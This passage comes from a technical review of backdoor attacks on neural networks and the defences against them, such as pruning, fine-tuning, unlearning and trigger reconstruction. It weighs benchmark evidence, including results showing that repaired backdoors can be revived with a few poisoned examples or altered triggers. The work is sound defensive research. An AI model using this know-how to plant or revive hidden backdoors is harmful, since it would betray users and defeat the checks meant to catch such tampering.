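After fine-pruning, the gap between the attacks is three percentage points. Both results are close to 10%, the share of pictures that would get the target label anyway if the ten classes were equally common and the test included the target class. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points for BadNets and left it unchanged for the trojaning attack.

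The other defences show no consistent gap. STRIP, which blends an input with clean pictures and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same, caught more of the computed triggers, while NEO, which covers parts of the picture and checks whether the prediction changes, caught fewer. Rebuilding each input to resemble ordinary pictures weakened the trojaning attack much more than BadNets, but it also lowered clean accuracy by over 11 points.

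The last row of the table matters most for the 2019 result, in which the reverse-engineered trigger landed in the wrong part of the picture in both trojaned networks. On matched networks, the same method's reconstructions overlapped the computed trigger slightly better than the BadNets trigger. Of three other reconstruction methods, one did better on the computed trigger and two did better on the BadNets trigger. A trigger computed from chosen neurons is therefore not always hard to reconstruct.

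Pang and colleagues also measured how far triggered and clean inputs rely on different neurons. They took the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer for clean inputs, $N_c$, and for triggered ones, $N_t$, and calculated

$$\text{NSR} = 1-\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}$$

The score is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if they share no neurons. It was 0.59 for BadNets and 0.61 for the trojaning attack, compared with 0.03 for a clean network. If targeting neurons worked by placing the hidden behaviour in neurons that clean inputs activate, the trojaning attack should have had a noticeably lower score. After fine-pruning, the scores were 0.20 for BadNets and 0.19 for the trojaning attack.

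### What the benchmark's version leaves out

The attack in this benchmark differs somewhat from the one Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2018. Pang and colleagues compute a trigger for two neurons in the second-to-last layer. They describe these as neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, whereas Liu and colleagues chose theirs by the strength of the incoming weights. Rarely active neurons are the easiest kind to prune. Pang and colleagues then retrain the network in much the same way as for BadNets, so the benchmark tests the computed trigger but not reconstructed training faces or retraining restricted to the last layers.

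Fine-pruning also combines pruning with fine-tuning. In a separate test with an 80% transparent trigger, fine-tuning the whole network for a user's task cut the trojaning attack's success rate from 91.5% to 27.1%, and BadNets' from 72.4% to 30.4%. Fine-tuning may therefore have caused most of the drop in attack success in the fine-pruning results, and by removing both backdoors it could have hidden a difference in their resistance to pruning alone.

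Even so, the benchmark contradicts a simple version of the targeting view. Pang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, based on the other attacks in the benchmark. They say that an attack aimed at selected neurons is easier to prune than one that adjusts its trigger or network with respect to all neurons at once.

| Attack | How it works | Success before | Success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
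| Trojaning attack | Trigger computed from two neurons | 99.9% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial embedding | Triggered inputs made to resemble clean ones inside the network | 95.3% | 10.8% |
| Movable trigger | Network trained with the trigger in random positions | 96.7% | 58.7% |
| Latent backdoor | Triggered inputs made to resemble the target class inside the network | 100% | 72.4% |
| Co-optimisation | Trigger and network adjusted together | 100% | 73.1% |

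The latent backdoor and co-optimisation fit the explanation, but the movable trigger does not. Its attacker tunes nothing to the neurons and only varies where the trigger appears during training, yet the attack still succeeded more than half the time after fine-pruning. Perhaps a trigger that works anywhere in the picture has to use more of the network's existing features than one fixed in a corner.

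A further result raises doubts about how much the chosen neurons matter in this version. The trojaning attack's success rate rose from 91.5% to 98.9% when the researchers trained the infected network from scratch instead of retraining a clean one. A network trained from new random weights has no neuron that corresponds to the one chosen in the old network. If the trigger came from the old network, its pattern must have been easy to learn for reasons other than its link to particular neurons.

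In the other result, the trojaning attack's computed trigger made the hidden behaviour more fragile. Pang and colleagues planted solid triggers in networks trained on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then adapted the networks to the small photographs. Afterwards BadNets still worked 77.0% of the time, but the trojaning attack worked only 26.9% of the time. They suggest that stronger attacks fit the original data too closely to survive the adaptation.

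### BackdoorBench and the problem of an easy opponent

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks, including the trojaning attack, and 32 defences, including fine-pruning and five newer ways of ranking neurons. It extends a 2022 conference paper by adding 12 attacks and 23 defences. It evaluates 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four network designs, four datasets and five proportions of poisoned data.

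The paper's written analysis does not discuss how the trojaning attack fares against pruning. It presents its results for individual pairings mainly as a heat map of a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The score is convenient for ranking defences, but it can hide differences in how much of each attack survives. Pang and colleagues' fine-pruning results give about 0.91 for BadNets and 0.93 for the trojaning attack. The trojaning attack looks easier to remove because it started from a higher success rate, although slightly more of it survived.

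The heat map shows that most defences deal easily with BadNets. Blend, an equally old attack that lays a faint picture over the whole image, resisted most of them on all four datasets, although its attacker chooses no neurons and does not prepare for pruning. Finding that an attack is harder to remove than BadNets is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of its resistance.

One measurement does distinguish the trojaning attack from BadNets on the same ResNet. Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly the network's loss on triggered pictures rises when the weights change a little. For a network at a low point of its loss $L$, a small change $\delta$ in the weights $\theta$ gives

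$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss. Large values of $H$ mean that a small change can do a lot of damage. In this test, the BadNets backdoor sat at a sharp point, while the trojaning attack's backdoor sat at a point even flatter than the one for clean pictures. Wu and colleagues suspect that the BadNets signal follows a path of unusually high activation, which makes it sensitive.

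A flat point could help a trojan survive small disturbances, and so make it harder to find with scores based on neuron sensitivity. That would fit the targeting view, but two of the other attacks, which hide a smooth pattern or a wave across the picture, were flat in the same way without any chosen neurons. The formula also describes only small changes, and pruning a neuron is a large one.

The benchmark's version of the trojaning attack also behaves differently from the original. Its success depended mainly on the number of target neurons, and it worked well only with enough of them. For the original attack, Yingqi Liu and colleagues found that one neuron was usually best.

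Wu and colleagues found two influences on defences that the 2019 comparison did not hold constant:

- **The share of poisoned examples.** Attack success after pruning by channel Lipschitzness mostly rose with this share. After fine-pruning it first rose and then fell sharply. The benchmark goes no higher than 10%, whereas half of the trojaning attacker's retraining examples carry the trigger.
- **The dataset.** Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets. A method that removes a backdoor from a ten-class network may do much less for a face recogniser with thousands of labels.

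### Transformers and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from convolutional image networks. Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer processes its input in blocks, and each block adds its output to a running list of activations:

$$a_{l+1}=a_l+F_l(a_l)$$

The term $a_l$ on its own is a residual connection, which carries the earlier activations past the block unchanged. ResNets also have residual connections, but VGG-Face does not, so its trigger can affect the output only through the neurons of FC6. In a network with residual connections, some of the trigger's signal can bypass the neurons of any given block, so removing those neurons may not stop the signal. An attacker who targets one neuron in such a network also has less control over the signal's route.

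Wu and colleagues found a sign that residual connections matter. They mixed equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures and identified the ones that activated each neuron most. They then scored each layer by the highest share of triggered pictures among any one neuron's top pictures. The scores were fairly stable across attacks and datasets in two network designs with residual connections. In a VGG network, which lacks them, the scores varied widely and were sometimes very low, even near the output. The researchers suggest that residual connections may amplify the trigger's signal, but they call the analysis preliminary. It did not include ViT-B/16, the image transformer in their benchmark.

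Some pruning scores do not transfer directly to transformers. The batch-statistic score needs stored means and variances, which ViT-B/16 lacks because it uses a different kind of normalisation. Wu and colleagues note that their benchmark's implementations of ANP and entropy pruning also use batch-normalisation layers. A defender of a transformer also has to decide whether to prune single neurons, attention heads (the parts that pass information between words or image patches), or both.

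*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* reports only partial success with language models, and its figures do not compare a trojan built around chosen neurons with an ordinary backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* studies something closer to a neuron-targeted trojan in a current system but does not test pruning. Wu and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark to language models. Neither the 2019 gap nor its near absence in the later benchmark therefore reliably indicates how a neuron-targeted trojan in a language model would respond to pruning.

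### An experiment that would decide the matter

In the 2018 attack, the choice of neuron affects the finished network only by determining the trigger's pattern and the layer after which retraining begins. An experiment can vary these two separately.

The 65-person version of VGG-Face would be a practical test network. At the speed Yingqi Liu and colleagues reported, reconstructing a face for each label would take about two hours, compared with three and a half days for the full version. Researchers would compute one trigger and plant it in copies of the same clean network in two ways. One set of copies would follow the trojaning recipe, using reconstructed faces and retraining only the later layers. The other would learn the trigger from real photographs, with every layer free to change. Both sets would use the same target label, trigger position and share of triggered examples, and they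 should have similar clean accuracy and attack success before pruning.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. A third set of copies, retrained on real photographs but only in the later layers, would separate the effect of the training examples from the effect of which layers are retrained. The researchers would also repeat everything with a comparison trigger computed from a neuron in a separately trained network. This trigger would have the same size and speckled look but no designed link to any neuron in the network under test. A random noisy square cannot match the original trigger as closely as another computed trigger can.

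The researchers would then prune every copy using several scores: average activation, sensitivity to small disturbances, the recovery test of RNP, and response to a reverse-engineered trigger. They should also include a ranking by response to the real trigger. No defender has that ranking, but it would show whether a better one could help. They would prune FC6, the layer after it and the last convolutional layer separately, without fine-tuning, and compare attack success at the same loss of clean accuracy. Copies retrained without a trigger would show how much of that loss is unrelated to the backdoor.

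| Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The computed trigger resists pruning under both ways of planting it, and the comparison trigger does not | Targeting neurons causes the resistance |
| Both triggers resist, but only after the trojaning recipe | The examples or the restricted retraining cause it |
| Even the real-trigger ranking removes the trojan only at a high cost in clean accuracy | The trojan shares neurons that clean inputs need |
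| The real-trigger ranking removes it cheaply, and the other scores do not | Defenders rank neurons badly |

More than one of the table's explanations could be true, because the top two rows concern the cause of the resistance and the bottom two concern how it works. For example, targeting might cause a trojan to share neurons with the normal task.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. Pang and colleagues compared three versions of BadNets that differ only in how the attacker designs the trigger, but they measured attack success, not resistance to pruning. *Neural Cleanse* used the real triggers for two trojaned networks to identify the most responsive neurons, but it reports pruning only by the reverse-engineered ranking. Pruning the same layer by the real-trigger ranking would have taken little extra computation and shown whether the trojan survived because the defender removed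 the wrong neurons.

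## Whether retraining removes what pruning leaves

After *Neural Cleanse* pruned 30% of a layer in the trojaned face recogniser with the square trigger, the trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures. Brief further training on ordinary photographs, without pruning or using a trigger, cut attack success from 99.9% to 10.91% in that network and to 0% in the one with the watermark trigger. The same kind of training left attack success above 93% in all four BadNets networks.

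### One pass over clean photographs

*Neural Cleanse* retrained each network for one epoch, a single pass over the training examples. It used a random 10% of the original training data, except for PubFig, which was so small that it used all of it. It compared clean fine-tuning, which left these pictures unaltered, with unlearning, which added a trigger to a fifth of them but kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to ignore the trigger. It ran unlearning once with the reverse-engineered trigger, the only one a real defender would have, and once with the attacker's. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the success rate of the attacker's trigger.

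| Network | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Unlearning, reverse-engineered trigger | Unlearning, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 98.54% / 99.90% | 97.38% / 93.37% | 97.69% / 0.57% | 97.77% / 0.29% |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 96.51% / 97.40% | 92.02% / 95.69% | 92.91% / 0.14% | 90.06% / 0.19% |
| YouTube Face (BadNets) | 97.50% / 97.20% | 97.80% / 95.10% | 97.90% / 6.70% | 97.90% / 0% |
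| PubFig (BadNets) | 95.69% / 97.03% | 97.69% / 93.30% | 97.38% / 6.09% | 97.38% / 1.41% |
| Trojaned, square | 70.80% / 99.90% | 79.50% / 10.91% | 79.20% / 3.70% | 79.60% / 0% |
| Trojaned, watermark | 71.40% / 97.60% | 79.50% / 0% | 78.80% / 0% | 79.60% / 0% |

Unlearning with the reverse-engineered trigger worked on all six networks, and the researchers consider it the best of their repairs. It takes more computation than pruning but ten to a hundred times less than training from scratch. It also reduced attack success to below 4.2% on the BadNets networks with randomly coloured squares.

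The reverse-engineered trigger accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success from unlearning in the BadNets networks, but very little of it in the trojaned ones. Retraining on clean photographs alone achieved 89 of the 96 percentage points of that reduction for the square trigger, and all of it for the watermark. The good unlearning results therefore don't show that the reverse-engineered triggers were accurate. In these two networks, they activated mostly different neurons from the real triggers.

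The repair removed the trojan and raised clean accuracy in the trojaned networks from about 71% to 79%, slightly above the 77.2% that the researchers measured for the network before the attack. On traffic signs, by contrast, clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and left the backdoor almost intact.

### Why the trojan gave way

*Neural Cleanse* attributes the difference to how each attack changes the network. The trojaning attack retunes specific neurons, so retraining on clean inputs disables it by resetting a few of them. BadNets trains every layer on poisoned data, which is much harder to undo. The paper presents this as a trade-off for the attacker: targeting specific neurons protects a trojan from filtering and pruning but makes it more vulnerable to retraining.

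One of the paper's own networks doesn't fit this explanation. The PubFig attack trained only the last four layers, yet its backdoor still worked 93.30% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. Evidently, a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without involving every layer. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of pruning, in which the trojaning attack unpredictably changes many neurons the attacker did not choose. If the trojan involves many neurons, resetting a few should not be enough to stop it.

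The amount of retraining is another possible cause. One epoch on a tenth of the data covers far more pictures for some networks than for others. A tenth is roughly 262,000 of VGG-Face's 2.6 million or so training photographs, but only about 37,600 pictures for YouTube Face and 3,500 for traffic signs. The PubFig network saw 5,850. The trojaned networks therefore had at least roughly seven times as much retraining as any BadNets network. The researchers report that unlearning is generally insensitive to the amount of data, but they don't report the same for clean fine-tuning.

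The trojaned networks also had more to correct. Suppose a neuron with activation $a_h$ feeds the score of label $k$ through the weight $v_{h,k}$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual training loss $L$, the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{h,k}} = (p_k - y_k)\,a_h$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. The weight changes only if the neuron is active and the network's probability for the label is wrong. A network that already classifies clean pictures correctly and confidently gives training almost nothing to change. The BadNets networks misclassified between 1.5% and 4.3% of clean test pictures, whereas the trojaned networks misclassified about 29%. The attacker had retrained their last layers on reconstructed faces that look little like real people, so real photographs would be expected to produce large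 corrections, whichever neurons the attacker had chosen.

Tests on matched networks give mixed support for the idea that neuron-targeted trojans are more fragile. In the benchmark by Pang and colleagues, the trojaning attack and BadNets had similar success rates after fine-tuning. But adapting the networks from large photographs to small ones weakened the trojaning attack far more. Their version of the attack retrained on real data, so the reconstructed faces cannot explain that difference.

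### Silent neurons and active ones

Clean fine-tuning cannot directly change neurons that are inactive on every clean input, so a trojan that relied only on such neurons should have survived it, unless changes elsewhere in the network outweighed the trojan. The repair therefore suggests that the trojan relied at least partly on neurons that are active on ordinary faces, though the chosen neuron itself may not be one of them.

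For example, suppose neuron N outputs 0 on clean faces and 10 when the trigger is present. N feeds neuron H with a weight of 1, and H also receives 2 from the rest of the face. H feeds the target label with a weight of 1, and other neurons give the correct label a score of 3.

| | Correct label | Target label, clean face | Target label, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack (H's weight is 1) | 3 | 2 | 12 |
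| After fine-tuning (H's weight is 0.2) | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

On a clean face of someone other than the target, the attacked network gives the target label a probability of 0.27. The gradient for H's weight is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, so training lowers the weight. Once the weight has fallen to 0.2, the trigger no longer changes the answer. If the correct label had scored 8 instead of 3, the gradient would have been about a hundred times smaller and the weight would hardly have changed.

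The weight from N to H is still 1, because N was inactive throughout. The trojan has stopped working, but half of its route is intact. Raising H's weight slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3, would make the trojan work again, giving the target label 3.6 when the trigger is present and only 0.6 on a clean face. A stronger trigger that pushes N to 14 would also work without changing the network, because the target label would then score 3.2.

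The trojaned face recognisers may resemble this example. In their second-to-last layer, the neurons that respond most to the triggers are partly active on clean faces, as H is. Nobody has reported whether neuron 81, one layer earlier, is silent like N.

Kang Liu and colleagues would also expect a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task to resist pruning but be vulnerable to fine-tuning. The trojaning attacker may have caused this sharing unintentionally. The evidence is indirect, however, because the pruning test in *Neural Cleanse* used a poor ranking of neurons and the fine-tuning test gave the trojaned networks more data.

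### Retraining only the last layers

People who download a network often keep most of it and train a new final part for their own task. This is much less thorough than fine-tuning every layer, and a trojan in the part they keep can survive.

Yingqi Liu and colleagues tested this with their age recogniser. They had trojaned it at its third convolutional layer, so the attacker's changes were in the layers after that one. They then retrained the last two layers, FC8 and softmax, to recognise gender instead of age. Softmax only converts scores into probabilities, so only FC8's weights changed. The old target label, an age band, no longer existed, and the researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger lowered accuracy.

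| Gender recogniser built from | Accuracy on normal faces | Accuracy on faces with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The benign network | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| The trojaned network | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The trigger lowered the benign version's accuracy by 1.9 points and the trojaned version's by 20.2. Guessing between two labels is right about half the time, so a trigger that only scrambled the answer could not have lowered accuracy much further. But the attacker has lost control over the answer, and 56.0% accuracy does not show whether the trigger pushes faces towards one gender or just confuses the network.

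The benign version also helps locate the part of the trojan that survives. The trigger excites the chosen neuron in both versions, because the attacker retrains only the layers after that neuron. Exciting it did almost no harm in the benign version, so the damage in the trojaned version must come from the layers that the attacker retrained and the user kept.

Whether the attack survives retraining therefore depends heavily on which layer the attacker chooses. A user of the face recogniser who replaced both layers after FC6 with newly trained ones would remove everything the attacker had changed. The trigger would still excite neuron 81, but nothing would connect that neuron to the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker who expects users to replace the last layers has to start at an earlier layer, as in the age recogniser.

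*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker trains all the convolutional layers on the original data and selects no neurons, so this is not a neuron-targeted trojan. Alongside these layers, the attacker trains a second network that turns a picture of the wanted answer into a small patch. The convolutional layers learn to respond to the patch as they would to the picture. To make a network mistake a bird for a guinea pig, for instance, the attacker generates a patch from a photograph of a guinea pig and adds it to the picture of the bird. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which task the network will end up performing.

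The researchers put this trojan into VGG-16 and built a classifier for five kinds of flower on top of its convolutional layers. When they trained only the new classifier, accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% using clean layers, and the attack succeeded 38.15% of the time. In a clean network, the same patches produced the target label 3.14% of the time. Fine-tuning all the layers raised accuracy to as much as 95.24% and reduced attack success to 18.20%.

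The size of the training adjustments affected how far attack success fell. Large adjustments eliminated the trojan but also lowered accuracy. A user who sees only accuracy would naturally choose the setting with the best accuracy, which left attack success between 17% and 29%.

### Bringing a backdoor back with a few examples

An attack success rate near zero shows that the trigger no longer works at the time of testing. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked how easily the backdoor returns. They used five methods to repair networks that had four kinds of backdoor, all learned from poisoned data. One method was ANP, which prunes neurons based on their sensitivity, and the others retrained the network in various ways. They then trained each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, most of them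 clean and a few with the trigger and the false label. These triggered pictures amounted to less than 1% of the number used to create the backdoor.

All five repairs failed this test. Attack success rose by an average of about 82 percentage points after ANP and 85 after FST, one of the best retraining methods. Clean networks given the same 1,000 pictures did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have retained something that made it easy to relearn. The test did not include training on clean data alone, so the results don't suggest that a backdoor returns by itself. The danger is that an attacker could slip a few examples into later training data.

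Unlearning with the attacker's real trigger was the exception. In ResNet-18 with 5% of the data poisoned, it reduced average attack success to 1.34%, and the extra training raised this only to 2.22%. BTI-DBF, one of the five failed repairs, also used unlearning, but with a reverse-engineered trigger. Min and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions miss part of what the network learned about the real trigger.

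That is a reason for caution about the trojaned face recognisers. Their reverse-engineered triggers matched the real ones much less closely than in the BadNets networks, so unlearning may have left more of the trojan behind than the success rates of 3.7% and 0% suggest. Min and colleagues studied only data poisoning, so their results cannot show whether it did. *Neural Cleanse* does not report retraining the repaired networks on triggered examples.

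To explain the difference between repairs, the researchers mixed the weights of each backdoored network, $\theta_0$, with those of its repaired version, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1$$

At $t = 1$ the mixture is the repaired network, and at $t = 0$ it is the backdoored one. After unlearning with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other repairs, attack success exceeded 20% once the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half. Those other repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, before the weights had moved far enough from those that made it work.

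The researchers built a repair called path-aware minimisation on this finding. At each step, the defender moves a short distance $\rho$ from the current weights $\theta$ back towards the backdoored ones, and trains the network to give correct answers from there:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(x;\;\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert_2}\right),\,y\right)\right]$$

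The training pictures include clean ones and ones with a reverse-engineered trigger, all correctly labelled. Because the network has to work even when its weights shift back towards the backdoor, training moves it further from the backdoor. In ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned data, average attack success was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after an attempt to revive the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attempt raised attack success from 1.56% to 7.48%, so the repair was less secure there, though still far better than the other repairs.

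### Changing the trigger instead

An attacker who cannot retrain a repaired network can still change the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for a single change, of at most 5% of each pixel's range, that would make an old trigger work again on many pictures. They tested seven backdoors and six repairs on small photographs in ten classes.

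Altering the trigger raised attack success by an average of 76.94 points when the researchers had access to the repaired network's weights, and by 42.95 points when they could only send it pictures and read its scores. One of the seven backdoors is called "Trojan", but the researchers class it as data poisoning, so it does not test the 2018 method. Its success rate was between 0.54% and 8.93% after the different repairs. The altered trigger raised this to between 87.61% and 97.28% with access to the weights, and to between 40.18% and 80.47% without it.

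Not all of these gains come from the original backdoor, because a small, carefully computed change to an input can also fool a network that never had one. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same attack on clean networks.

| Network and pictures | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, scores only | Repaired, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ten classes | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
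| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, ten classes | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

Only the difference in vulnerability between repaired and clean networks is evidence of a remaining backdoor. In ResNet-18, on the ten-class images used for the headline results, this difference is 9 points with access to the weights and 3 points without it. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences are 31 and 27 points. The repaired networks are more vulnerable than clean ones in every row, though sometimes only slightly.

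The researchers also looked for the remains of the backdoor inside the repaired networks. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored network and compared their activations on triggered pictures in three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). With $S$ as a measure of similarity between two networks at one layer, they averaged over $N$ layers:

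$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The score is 1 if these neurons behave as they did in the backdoored network and 0 if they behave as in a clean one. It stayed high after several repairs that had cut attack success almost to zero. It was notably high after FST, which resets the final layers and then retrains the network. We would expect this if the repair broke the link to the target label but left the neurons that detect the trigger in place, as in the example with N and H.

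Min and colleagues also tested altered triggers, and controlled for the same problem more directly. They penalised any alteration that also fooled a network whose backdoor they had removed using the real trigger. Attack success on repaired networks still rose by an average of 66.13 points, while clean networks were hardly affected. They describe this attack as needing only queries, but they computed the alterations using a retrained copy of the repaired network, which an outsider would not normally have. When they used alterations computed for one repair method against the others, attack success averaged 32.1%.

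Pruning-based repairs have the same problem. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) proposes a repair called IMS and tests it on traffic signs against an attacker who can query the repaired network without limit and adapt the trigger to each picture. The attack's success rate stayed below 50% in only half of the cases. IMS did about as well as one of the two fine-tuning methods in the comparison and slightly worse than the other, SAU. Even after repair with SAU, the network often mislabeled the altered pictures, though less often with the label the attacker wanted.
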